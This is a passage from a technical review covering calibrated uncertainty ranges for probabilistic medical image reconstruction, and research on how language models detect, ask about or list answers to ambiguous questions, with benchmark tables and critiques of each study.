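Cheung, Netherton and colleagues (2025), in *Metric-Guided Conformal Bounds for Probabilistic Image Reconstruction*, apply it to the quantity a doctor wants to know. Their program reconstructs the same scan many times, calculates the quantity from each reconstruction, and takes the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles. It then uses past cases to correct each end of the range separately, so that the range should contain the true value 90% of the time.

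In one test, they estimated the volume of fat in chest slices from only 15 X-ray views. They made 100 reconstructions of each slice, used 596 slices for calibration and tested the ranges on another 199. In a second test, on radiotherapy planning, they used 30 of 40 patients for calibration. They repeated both tests with 1,000 random divisions of the data. The table shows how often the ranges contained the true value.

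| Quantity | Range for the quantity, calibrated | Range for the quantity, uncalibrated | Ranges for pixels, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat volume | 90.2% | 80.4% | 31.6% |
| Highest radiation dose to the heart | 93.2% | 57.6% | 65.0% |
| Left lung volume | 93.5% | 24.7% | 2.5% |
| Right lung volume | 93.0% | 17.6% | 0% |

Agreement among reconstructions can be misleading. Ten reconstructions of the same patient gave similar lung volumes, but the true volume was usually outside their uncalibrated range.

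The pixel ranges did badly even though they were calibrated for pixels. For fat volume, they were also about three times as wide as the range calibrated for the volume itself. The pixel method makes one image from the low end of every pixel's range and another from the high end, then calculates the fat volume in each. The software counts a pixel as fat only if its value lies in a certain band. Raising every pixel's value can move tissue into or out of that band, so the two images don't necessarily contain the least and the most fat.

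The radiotherapy ranges contained the truth more often than the 90% target, probably because there were only 30 calibration patients. The target allows a 5% error at each end. Using the second largest of the 30 figures would allow an error of 2 in 31, or 6.5%, so the largest has to be used. Each end then misses at most 1 time in 31, so the range should contain the truth at least about 93.5% of the time.

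The fat result may be slightly optimistic for new patients. The 795 slices came from 265 people, and judging by the numbers, the researchers seem to have divided the data by slice instead of by person. If so, slices from one person could appear in both the calibration set and the test set.

### Bounds without a learned prior

Another approach uses neither a learned prior nor past cases. Haldar (2022), in *On Ambiguity in Linear Inverse Problems*, considers every image x that fits the measurement y to within an allowance for noise, ε:

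‖Ax − y‖ ≤ ε.

He then calculates each pixel's lowest and highest values across these images. If the forward model is right and the noise is no larger than ε, the pixel's true value must lie between them. Unlike a conformal guarantee, this one holds for each patient separately.

These bounds are often too wide to be useful. If any null-space pattern changes a pixel, the measurement alone puts no bounds on that pixel. In the two-pixel example, the measurement fixes only the average at 0.5, so either pixel could have any value, as in (100, −99). Even if brightness is restricted to between 0 and 1, each pixel could still be anything from black to white.

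Haldar also tested the method on a brain MRI scan that sampled about 30% of the usual frequencies. The scanner's 32 receiver coils together supplied enough data to determine the image if there had been no noise. Even so, the bounds were far apart for most pixels, and few pixels were certain to be brighter or darker than their neighbours. One reason is that the method has to allow for the worst possible noise. It also includes images that look nothing like a brain, which a learned prior would exclude.

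The guarantee also depends on choosing ε correctly. When Haldar first calculated ε from the scanner's electronic noise, no image fitted the data, because the patient's movement and blood flow added other errors. He then used a rough estimate, which he described as not rigorously justified.

The same calculation works for any weighted sum of pixels, and some sums have much tighter bounds than the individual pixels. In the two-pixel example, the total brightness is exactly 1, although either pixel alone could have any value. The average brightness of a large region may also be well determined in a scan that leaves the fine detail uncertain.

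### Showing images or reporting one quantity

If a decision depends on one quantity, a range for that quantity is usually more useful than a set of images. In radiotherapy, for example, the highest dose to the heart should stay below 45 gray. A calibrated range of 36 to 42 gray would support the plan, while 36 to 49 would be a reason to review it. Ten possible images of the heart would leave the doctor to estimate the dose by eye. For the licence plate, an investigator mainly needs a list of the possible digits with reliable probabilities.

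Reporting a range for a quantity works only if someone can name the quantity in advance. A radiologist looking for anything unusual can't, and a range for fat volume gives no information about an unexpected lump. Reporting many quantities also weakens the guarantee. If a report contains seven separate 90% ranges, the method guarantees only that all seven are right in at least 30% of cases, since each can be wrong in a different 10%.

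Cheung and colleagues combine the two approaches by displaying the reconstructions whose values are closest to the ends of the calibrated range. When the value is fat volume, a doctor can see which parts of the chest account for the difference between the low and high figures. Their method also flags reconstructions with values outside the range, some of which look plausible. But if the reconstruction program is strongly biased, it may produce no image close to one end of the range, and the nearest one would then be misleading.

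## How language models treat ambiguous questions

Language models usually give one answer to an ambiguous question, even when they can identify the ambiguity in a separate test. Su and Cardie showed this in May 2026 with a sample of 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them ambiguous.

### Judging ambiguity and acting on it

Su and Cardie gave ten models two tasks. In the first, the model judged whether a question was ambiguous. In the second, it responded to the question, and another model, GPT-5-nano, checked whether the reply contained one or more of an answer, a refusal and a clarifying question. The table gives the results for questions without supporting documents.

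| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
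| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Eight of the ten models recognised about 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous. Yet seven of the ten answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions, and the other three answered between 86% and 93%. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification in about 5% of cases, and no model refused more than 2% of the time. GPT-4.1 judged 75.5% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous but asked for clarification on about 0.3%, so it must have recognised at least 75.2% without asking. The gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it therefore can't be explained by models recognising ambiguity in some questions and asking about different ones.

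Su and Cardie call this pattern "knowing but not showing", but the table gives only weak evidence that the models can distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones. Most models also labeled many clear questions ambiguous, and Qwen2.5-14B applied that label to clear questions almost as often as to ambiguous ones. Averaged over the two kinds of question, the models' accuracy was between 51% and 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

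Some of these apparent false alarms could be correct, since AmbigQA's annotators may have missed interpretations. But Su and Cardie also tested the questions that annotators had rewritten to be specific, and every model except GPT-4 called between 37% and 65% of them ambiguous.

Models didn't reliably ask for clarification more often when questions were ambiguous, either. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked slightly more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones. Differences of a point or two between models mean little, because GPT-5-nano's labels for the replies weren't fully consistent. It labeled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions as containing an answer and almost none as containing a refusal or clarifying question, but only 91.7% as containing only an answer.

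Su and Cardie then repeated the tests with Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. The passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but the models asked for clarification even less often. On ambiguous questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of asking halved to 2.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. With the passages, GPT-4o recognised fewer ambiguous questions (62% instead of 80%) and more clear ones (64% instead of 38%). Su and Cardie infer that models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer. GPT-4o's results fit this explanation, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised more ambiguous questions with the passages than without.

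### Results for models from 2026

The ten models all date from 2025 or earlier. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in conversations with a simulated user. The simulated user worked from one interpretation, answered clarifying questions about it and corrected wrong assumptions. When given no instructions about ambiguity, both models tended to answer in the first turn.

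The test ran each of 1,142 AmbigQA questions once per interpretation, for a total of 3,649 conversations. Giving one fixed answer to each question would therefore satisfy about 31% of the simulated users. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.5% of the conversations without a wrong assumption or a needless question, and GPT-5.4 completed 31.8%. Real users would probably get better results, since they mean the most common interpretation more often than the others.

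Instructing GPT-5.4 to ask about ambiguity made it ask more questions but did not improve its judgement about which ones to ask. Its wrong assumptions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, while questions that it had already asked or that the user had already settled rose from 0.12 to 1.83 per conversation.

*ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, on turning questions into database queries. Some questions were ambiguous, such as "List recent courses", which doesn't specify how recent. The models were told they could write a query, ask for clarification or explain why the question had no answer. In a separate step, they classified about half of the ambiguous questions as answerable.

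The researchers then gave each model its own classification and let it respond. On ambiguous questions they had called answerable, the models asked for clarification 15% of the time. When given the correct classification for the same questions, they asked 80% of the time. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the rate rose from 3.0% to 59.6%. The prompt presented the classification as strong evidence, so part of the increase may be compliance. Still, these models usually asked when they were allowed to and had been told the question was ambiguous.

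Su and Cardie's answering task offered no such choice and told the models to answer, so some of the direct answers may also reflect compliance with that instruction. GPT-4.1 almost never asked for clarification in that task. But in a benchmark of whole conversations that penalises unnecessary turns, only Gemini 3.1 Pro had a better clarification policy by the main measure, according to *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026). Some models with high success rates scored poorly because their conversations were too long. The low asking rates therefore describe how models behave when someone simply wants an answer, and don't show that the models are unable to ask well.

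### Why models answer by default

Su and Cardie suggest that training causes models to answer directly by default. Developers commonly train models to give replies that human raters find helpful. If raters prefer direct answers over clarifying questions, a model that asks for clarification will earn lower rewards. Su and Cardie inferred this from the models' behaviour; they didn't train any models or examine raters' scores.

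Training experiments give indirect support to the idea that ordinary rewards teach models not to withhold answers. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that was rewarded for declining unanswerable questions and explaining what was missing. It matched or beat much larger models at this, and larger models weren't consistently more reliable than smaller ones. The result shows that rewards can teach a model to withhold an answer, but it doesn't establish that ordinary rewards taught other models to answer when they should have declined.

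An experiment by Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, points to another possible cause, the small share of ambiguous questions in training data. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to list the interpretations of a question with their answers. They rewarded it for covering all the valid answers to ambiguous questions and for avoiding extra answers to clear ones. The original training set for questions about a passage contained 741 ambiguous questions and 5,727 clear ones. Trained on this mix, the model found every valid answer for only 15.5% of the ambiguous test questions. When the researchers repeated the ambiguous examples until they outnumbered the clear ones three to one, the figure rose to 61.0%. On database questions, the same change raised it from 9.2% to 74.1%.

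Both versions used the same reward rule, which favoured several answers whenever a question was ambiguous. A model can therefore learn to give single answers because most of its training questions are clear, even if no rater prefers single answers. However, the experiment measured whether the model listed several answers, and a model might learn to ask for clarification under different conditions.

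Missing knowledge may also contribute. In Su and Cardie's test, the best model answered every rewritten version correctly for only about 22% of the ambiguous questions. A model that has learned about only one Annie film can't name the actress in another. But missing knowledge can't explain why models that recognise an ambiguity don't ask about it, since asking which film the user means doesn't require knowing the cast of each. None of these experiments tested Su and Cardie's explanation directly by changing how human raters score clarifying questions.

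### Why repeated replies don't reveal the interpretations

A language model chooses each piece of text at random according to probabilities, so asking the same question again can produce a different reply. This resembles drawing posterior samples of an image, but a language model's probabilities describe how it tends to reply, which may differ from what users tend to mean.

When a model gives different replies to the same question, the question may be ambiguous, the model may not know the answer, or the replies may differ only in wording. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) uses the example "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. If a model replies ten times and gives each name five times, it may be switching between the films, but a model that doesn't know the answer to a clear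 question can produce the same even split. Ten replies can also be worded differently and still name the same person.

The model might also name Johansson all ten times. Its replies would then have no spread, although the question is just as ambiguous. Such a model behaves like the rule that always returns (1,0) in the two-pixel example.

Saparina and Lapata found this kind of repetition when they sampled answers from the 4-billion-parameter model before its special training. On 131 ambiguous database questions, no set of five or ten samples included all the valid answers. The share of valid answers found rose from 21.2% with one sample to 24.2% with five, and stayed there with ten. If a second interpretation had even a 10% chance of appearing in each sample, about 65% of ten-sample sets would have included it. Faulty queries can't fully explain this result, because about half of the model's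 single queries were correct.

Drawing ten samples instead of one helped slightly on questions about a passage, raising the share of questions with every valid answer found from 10.6% to 18.7%. When asked once to think about possible interpretations and list the answers, the same model found every valid answer for 35.8% of questions. Items in a list can depend on earlier ones, whereas separate samples are independent and can all repeat the same choice.

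These results come from one small model with standard sampling settings. Tang and colleagues tested larger models and found that resampling recovered more of the answers, but not all. Fifty samples from GPT-5.5 gave exactly the right set of answers for 21% of 100 carefully checked questions, while a single request to list every plausible answer did so for 35%.

Consulting several models isn't a dependable solution either. Sullutrone and colleagues looked at database questions on which at least five models each leaned towards one interpretation when they answered without asking for clarification. On average, 94% of those models leaned towards the same one. Agreement between models can therefore reflect a shared default and is poor evidence that a question is clear.

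### Methods for detecting ambiguity

A measure called semantic entropy removes the variation due to wording. A program samples several replies, groups those with the same meaning and calculates

H = −Σ P(c given q) ln P(c given q),

where q is the question, the sum runs over the groups c, and P(c given q) is the share of replies in each group. Five replies naming Holloway and five naming Johansson give 0.69, however the model words them. Ten replies naming Johansson give 0. But an even split caused by ignorance also gives 0.69, so the measure can't separate ignorance from ambiguity. It also misses any interpretation that never appears in the samples.

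A method called ICE, short for input clarification ensembling, addresses the first problem. The model writes several clarified versions of the question, such as one for each film, and answers each version. The program then compares the answers:

ambiguity = H(all answers together) − average H(answers to one version).

If the model always answers Holloway for the 1967 film and Johansson for the 2016 film, the first term is 0.69 and the second is 0, so the whole spread counts as ambiguity. If the model is guessing between two names on a clear question, every clarified version still gives an even split, so both terms are 0.69 and the difference is 0. Guo and colleagues use a similar calculation to separate noise from missing information in a scan.

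ICE is only as good as the clarified questions the model writes. If the model never writes a version for the 1967 film, the answers omit that interpretation. If it writes one about the voice of Mowgli instead, the answers differ because the question has changed.

CIRCLECLAR, which Tang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, starts from the answers and checks each one:

1. The program asks the model several times to list all plausible answers, then merges answers with the same meaning.
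2. For each answer, the model writes a clarified question that should have only that answer. For Holloway, this could be "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film *The Jungle Book*?"
3. The model answers the clarified question several times from scratch.
4. The program keeps the original answer if it is the most frequent reply and its share of the replies reaches a set threshold.

The number of remaining answers suggests whether the model should abstain (none), answer (one), or ask for clarification (two or more). Interpretations that lead to the same answer count as one answer.

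The method estimates what Tang and colleagues call model ambiguity, the number of valid answers a particular model can give. World ambiguity is the number of valid answers that exist. A model that has learned only about the 2016 film has a model ambiguity of one for the snake question, although the world ambiguity is at least two.

They tested four models on two sets of AmbigQA questions and one set of database questions. CIRCLECLAR recovered the answers best in seven of the twelve combinations of model and question set. The table gives the results for two of the models on the 100 carefully checked questions. The F1 score combines the share of returned answers that are valid with the share of valid answers returned, and 100 is perfect.

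| Method | F1, GPT-5.4-mini | F1, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 samples | 55.5 | 61.8 |
| One request to list all answers | 59.4 | 68.5 |
| ICE | 63.9 | 77.9 |
| CIRCLECLAR | 74.1 | 68.9 |

The check in steps 2 to 4 mainly removes invalid answers, which helps smaller models most because they produce more of them. With GPT-5.5, CIRCLECLAR was hardly better than asking once for a list. ICE did better, but it had an advantage because the researchers chose its cut-off for each model and dataset to maximize its score.

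CIRCLECLAR also did best overall at detecting model ambiguity, and in most settings at choosing whether to answer, ask or abstain. Most rival detectors did little better than chance at detecting model ambiguity, although earlier studies had found them good at detecting world ambiguity. The comparison somewhat favours CIRCLECLAR, because its test is nearly the same as the one Tang and colleagues used to decide which answers a model could supply. They gave the model clarified questions from the dataset and checked whether it returned each reference answer. In CIRCLECLAR, the model writes the clarified questions itself.

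An answer that passes the check may still be wrong, because a model can repeat the same factual error every time. The rule for choosing a response can also fail when a model can tell that there are two films but can supply a name for only one. CIRCLECLAR counts one answer, so under the rule the model gives it without asking. A user who meant the other film would get the wrong name, even though the model could have mentioned that another version exists.

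### Ambiguity collapse and contested terms

The user can resolve the ambiguity in the snake question by naming a film. People disagree more deeply about terms such as "hate speech", because they dispute what the term should cover. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that language models are increasingly settling such disputes without anyone noticing. They use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a term has several legitimate interpretations and a model picks one, bypassing the debate through which people normally work out its meaning.

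Online platforms use language models to label hate speech, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite studies in which different models applied different implicit definitions of it. A platform that chooses a model may therefore also choose a definition without realising it. In another of their examples, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT in 2023 to find library books that a state law prohibited because they depict "sex acts". A yes or no answer from the model does not show that a book such as the Bible is a borderline case.

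One argument against returning a single answer is that it can cause harm at three levels. People may lose practice in weighing interpretations for themselves. A user may mistake a value judgement for a neutral fact, as when a manager asks for the most "qualified" applicant and gets a single name. One interpretation can also become the default across society if researchers reuse a model's labels as correct answers or if many companies build on the same few models. The argument is conceptual and rests on examples, so it doesn't show how often these harms occur.

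A decision often requires a single interpretation. A moderator has to remove a post or leave it up, and a court has to rule on whether an insurance policy that covers "landscaping" covers the installation of a trampoline. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one interpretation too, and they object only when the choice causes one of the harms they describe.

The remaining dispute is about who chooses the interpretation and whether anyone can challenge it. A judge gives reasons and the losing side can appeal, but a language model can apply one interpretation to millions of posts with no identifiable person responsible for it. Having the model ask its user a clarifying question wouldn't fully solve this, because the people who wrote the posts also have a stake in what counts as hate speech.

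A platform could answer much of the objection by publishing its own definition and allowing appeals, so that the model applies an interpretation that people chose. Even a precise definition leaves borderline cases. For these, Gur-Arieh and colleagues point to a system that checks each post against several paraphrases of the same policy and sends it to human policymakers if the verdicts differ. Differing verdicts are a useful warning of ambiguity, but a model can apply the same interpretation to every paraphrase, so agreement is weaker evidence that the case is clear.

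## Giving several answers in one reply

A language model can also put several answers in the same reply. The user then gets the intended answer without another exchange, but has to read the others, some of which may be wrong or irrelevant.

### Three formats

Saparina and Lapata give an example from a conversation based on a passage about the successive rulers of Silesia, a region mostly in Poland. The user asks when Bohemia ruled there, and then asks, "What other state ruled it?" The second question could mean the state before Bohemia, the state after it, or a later one. The table shows three ways to reply. The first two follow Saparina and Lapata's example, and the probabilities in the last row are invented.

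| Format | Reply |
|---|---|
| One long answer | Greater Moravia ruled Silesia in the 9th century, followed later by the Polish state and the Holy Roman Empire. |
| Interpretations with answers | The state before Bohemia: Greater Moravia. The state after Bohemia: the early Polish state. The ruler in the 14th century: the Holy Roman Empire. |
| Answers with probabilities | The early Polish state, 50%. Greater Moravia, 30%. The Holy Roman Empire, 20%. |

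Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) made writing long answers a research task in *ASQA*. Their dataset builds on AmbigQA, and a single answer must cover the different interpretations of a factual question. Such an answer reads naturally and suits someone who had no particular interpretation in mind. Saparina and Lapata object that long answers tend to be wordy, often leave the interpretations unstated, and are hard for other software to use.

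Some answers also can't be combined naturally into one. In a database request for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers, and each interpretation needs its own query.

Listing each interpretation with its answer makes the assumptions explicit, so users can pick the interpretation they meant. The list becomes impractical when a question has many interpretations. IntentRL, Saparina and Lapata's method for training their 4-billion-parameter model to write such lists, limits each list to five interpretations, but about 7% of AmbigQA questions have more than five and some have as many as 41.

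A list with probabilities shows which answer is most likely but not why there are several. All three answers about Silesia are true, so 50% can only mean that half the people who ask this question want the state after Bohemia. In a list of possible diagnoses, 50% would mean an even chance that the patient has the disease.

### How IntentRL works

IntentRL uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward:

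1. The model receives a question with a passage or a description of a database. It reasons in writing about possible ambiguities, then lists up to five interpretations, each with an answer.
2. A program compares each listed answer with every valid answer in the dataset. Database queries score 1 if they return the same results and 0 otherwise. Text answers score between 0 and 1, depending on how many words they share.
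3. The program pairs listed answers with valid ones to make the total score as high as possible. Each answer can be in only one pair, so repeating a correct answer earns nothing extra.
4. If the question has several valid answers, the reward is recall, the total score divided by the number of valid answers. If it has only one, the reward is precision, the total score divided by the number of listed answers.
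5. The model replies to each question 16 times, and training makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely.

For the Silesia question, the trained model listed Greater Moravia, the early Polish state, the Piast duchy, the Holy Roman Empire and the Austrian Habsburg Monarchy. Suppose the dataset's valid answers are "Greater Moravia", "Polish state" and "Holy Roman Empire". Two listed answers match exactly and score 1 each. "Early Polish state" has three words, two of which match, and it includes both words of the valid answer. Its score is the harmonic mean of 2/3 and 1, which is 0.8. The reward is therefore

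(1 + 0.8 + 1) / 3 = 0.93.

Including the Piast duchy and the Habsburg Monarchy didn't lower the score, because recall doesn't penalise extra answers. Listing only the early Polish state would have scored 0.8 / 3 = 0.27. But if the question had been clear, with Greater Moravia as its only valid answer, the same five-item list would have scored 1/5 = 0.2.

These rules favour longer lists whenever ambiguity is more likely than not. Suppose the model has found two possible answers but can't tell whether both are valid or only the first. Giving only the first scores 1 if the question is clear and 0.5 if it is ambiguous, while giving both scores 0.5 if it is clear and 1 if it is ambiguous. Repeated examples made ambiguous questions three-quarters of the training mix, so a model with no other information does better by giving both.

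The method needs only valid answers for training. Datasets often already contain these because annotators disagreed, whereas written interpretations and clarifying questions are more expensive to collect. But because training uses only the answers, the reward doesn't depend on how the model words its interpretations. Saparina and Lapata therefore asked people to judge 172 interpretations from the two datasets. People judged that the interpretation fitted its answer about 90% of the time.

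The descriptions can still fail to show how the choices differ. In the published output for the film request, two descriptions refer to horror and thriller films with a budget of 20 million. One query applies the budget to both genres, but the other lacks a pair of parentheses, so the database would apply the budget only to thrillers. A user who can't read database code has no way to tell the two queries apart.

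### Coverage and needless answers

The table gives results for 131 ambiguous and 309 clear database questions. Here, recall is the share of valid answers found, and precision is the share of listed answers that are valid. All the models were instructed to give several answers when a question was ambiguous.

| Model | Recall, ambiguous | Every valid answer found, ambiguous | Precision, clear |
|---|---|---|---|
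| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, prompted | 22.5% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters, prompted | 46.2% | 18.3% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 49.5% | 14.5% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort, prompted | 50.3% | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, trained to copy correct lists | 68.5% | 58.8% | 74.7% |
| IntentRL, 4 billion parameters | 82.4% | 74.1% | 74.7% |

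IntentRL had been trained on questions from the same dataset, and the prompted models had not. On a second set of database questions that was new to IntentRL, it found every valid answer for 49.1% of the questions, compared with 38.2% for the large Qwen3 model. Its lead fell from 56 percentage points to 11. Much of its advantage therefore came from training on the first dataset. The model trained to copy correct lists did much worse on the new questions, at 9.1%.

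On conversational questions about a passage, IntentRL found every valid answer for 61.0% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 50.4% for the best prompted model using the same format. But on clear questions, IntentRL's precision was 40.7%, so about three in five of the answers it listed were wrong or unnecessary. A reply with one right answer and one unnecessary answer has a precision of 50%, and a second unnecessary answer lowers it to 33%.

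The training mix explains much of this. Without the repeated examples, precision on clear questions was 82.1%. But in the test set of 123 ambiguous and 932 clear questions, repeating the examples produced complete lists for about 56 more ambiguous questions. It also raised recall on clear questions from 82.1% to 90.9%, so replies to about 82 more of them included the right answer. But people asking the other clear questions would often have to sort through answers they didn't need.

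Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical work, extra interpretations are better than a wrong guess that isn't marked as a guess. That is reasonable when a mistake would be serious and the reader can recognise the right interpretation. A needless list does more harm when the reader can't recognise it, because the list makes a settled fact look doubtful. Saparina and Lapata didn't test how people use the lists or which format people prefer.

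### Comparison with a clarification method

Saparina and Lapata also compared IntentRL with ACT, a method that trains a model to ask clarifying questions. On conversational questions, IntentRL scored 83.0 and ACT 75.1 on an automatic measure of how close the answers were in meaning to the valid ones.

This isn't a fair test of listing against asking, because the difference could come from the models or the training as well as the format. ACT used Zephyr 7B, an older language model, and another model, Gemini Ultra 1.0, played the user.

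A second experiment removed some of these differences. The IntentRL model wrote a clarifying question, a large Qwen3 model supplied every reply a user might give, and IntentRL answered each reply. The combined answers included every valid answer for 55.3% of ambiguous conversational questions, compared with 61.0% for a direct list of answers. On database questions, the figures were 63.4% and 74.1%.

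Asking was still at a disadvantage because IntentRL's training covered writing lists but not clarifying questions. The score also required answers to cover every interpretation, while a real user who replies to a clarifying question needs an answer for only one. Listing the interpretations first made the clarifying questions more useful. Coverage on the conversational questions was 36.6% when the original 4-billion-parameter model asked without a list, and 52.9% with IntentRL's list.

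### Asking for answers with probabilities

A simpler approach is to ask an ordinary model for several answers with a probability for each. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Verbalized Sampling* as a remedy for models that keep giving the most typical answer. They attribute the problem to the human ratings used in training, because raters tend to prefer familiar text.

Asking for probabilities may add little variety, and most of the benefit seems to come from requesting a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared prompts that request answers with probabilities to a plain request for all the answers. With up to 50 answers per question, adding probabilities raised coverage from 88.6% to 89.8% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and lowered it from 89.8% to 84.3% for GPT-4o.

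Whether the probabilities are calibrated depends on what they are supposed to match. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), Zhang and colleagues compared them with how often each answer, such as the name of a country, occurs in a collection of text. A model could match those frequencies perfectly even if its probabilities didn't match the chance that each answer is right. The frequencies may also differ from how often users mean each answer. For example, writers may mention one Annie film far more often than the others without the same share of users asking about it.

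In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) compared the probabilities that models gave their answers with whether those answers were correct. They asked models to list all possible answers with probabilities that add up to 100%, including a "None of the above" entry for any answers the model didn't list. Without the 100% requirement, a model can give two incompatible answers probabilities that total 110%.

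*Hearsay or Fact?* measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. For GPT-4.1 on open-ended questions, the error was 0.277 when the model stated confidence in a single answer, 0.186 when it gave two guesses with probabilities, and 0.100 when it gave the full list. Leaving "None of the above" out of the list raised the error to 0.126. The full list also helped a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but its error was still 0.331. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the full list gave this small model worse calibration than a single confidence figure.

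These errors concern only the answer with the highest probability. When a model gives its top answer a 60% probability, that answer could be right 60% of the time even if the model divides the other 40% badly among the alternatives. Each question also had one right answer, so the test doesn't show whether the probabilities match how often users mean each interpretation.

### Training a model to state its confidence

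Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a model to give several answers and a confidence for each. The reward is

number of correct answers − average of (confidence − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. One of their examples gives tuberculosis a confidence of 0.4, and pneumonia and bronchitis 0.3 each. If the reference list of plausible diagnoses included the first two but not bronchitis, the reward would be

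2 − (0.6² + 0.7² + 0.3²) / 3 = 1.69.

The squared term encourages honest confidence. If an answer is right with probability r, stating confidence q gives an expected penalty of r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q², which is lowest when q equals r.

On medical cases, a set of three diagnoses from the new method contained 0.77 correct ones on average. Three separate replies from a model trained to give one answer contained 0.65, partly because they often repeated each other. The new method also used less than half as much text. But its first diagnosis was correct in 43% of cases, compared with 55% for the single-answer model, so the single-answer model would be better for a user who reads only the first diagnosis.

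The confidences were well calibrated on these cases, with an error of 0.01 for the first diagnosis, but poorly calibrated on general-knowledge questions from which Puri and colleagues had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. On those questions, the error for the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer model.

Even after training, the model in Puri and colleagues' experiment tended to give its three answers confidences that added up to 1, although the format allowed a lower total. A total of 1 implies certainty that one of the answers is right, but fewer than 30% of the sets contained the right answer. Adding an explicit "None of the above" entry might help, since it improved calibration in Wang and colleagues' tests, but the two experiments used different questions and training.

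Another option is to ask the model the same question many times and use the share of replies that give each answer as its probability. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) found that these shares were better calibrated than stated probabilities for GPT-4.1-mini, but less well calibrated for GPT-5.4-nano.

### Comparing a summary with the model's own samples

A stated distribution can also serve as a report of how the model itself would reply if asked repeatedly. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, tested how accurate such reports are:

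1. They sampled 50 replies from a model and obtained a written summary of its possible answers.
2. They sampled another reply and hid one word.
3. A second model predicted the hidden word twice, once after reading the 50 replies and once after reading the summary.
4. They measured the difference between the two predictions. A good summary should lead to the same prediction as the replies.

They compared summaries that models wrote directly with an ordinary single answer. When the models first reasoned about the possibilities, their summaries scored better than the single answer for only 3 of 16 models. When the models instead summarised 20 sampled replies, the summaries scored better for 15 models and the same for the other.

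Results for the largest Qwen2.5 model (72 billion parameters) show problems with both single answers and direct summaries. On 46% of questions, the samples contained different answers, so a single answer left some out. On 36%, the samples agreed, but the direct summary still offered several answers, including alternatives the model would rarely give.

This test measures agreement with the model's own replies. If a model names Scarlett Johansson every time someone asks who plays the snake in *The Jungle Book*, a summary that names only Johansson would get a perfect score. It would be accurate about the model but leave out the 1967 film. Still, the better summaries also contained the true answer more often. On one set of search questions, the true answer appeared in 71.3% of single answers, 74.1% of summaries written after reasoning, and 76.0% of summaries of samples.

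*Sample What You Say* (2026) addresses the reverse problem by training a model so that its sampled replies follow a distribution stated in the prompt.

### Ambiguous questions about images

"What is the man holding?" is ambiguous if a photograph shows several men. Unlike a blurred scan, the photograph may contain all the information needed, because the uncertainty is about which man the user means. A system can ask which one, or describe what each man is holding. If there is only one man, it should answer directly.

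Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *AMBISTEER*, try to produce this behaviour without retraining the model. Their method changes the activations, the numbers that a network calculates as it processes an image and a question:

1. They pair two responses to the same image and question. One asks or lists several possibilities, and the other picks one person or object.
2. They record the activations for both responses and average the differences over many pairs. The result is a steering vector, a direction in the activations that separates the two behaviours.
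3. A simple classifier uses a model's activations to predict whether a new question is ambiguous.
4. If it predicts ambiguity, the program adds a multiple of the steering vector to the activations while the model writes its response. Otherwise, it subtracts one. The prompt also tells the model to ask or list when the question is ambiguous.

The experiments used three models with about 8 billion parameters each, with one dataset for asking a clarifying question and another for listing several answers. Half of the test questions were ambiguous. The table shows averages over the models and datasets. A response counts as appropriate if the model asked or listed when the question was ambiguous, or answered directly when it was clear.

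| Method | Asked or listed, ambiguous | Asked or listed, clear | Appropriate overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, with the vector always added | 86.4% | 66.3% | 59.0% |
| AmbiSteer | 73.6% | 17.0% | 77.0% |

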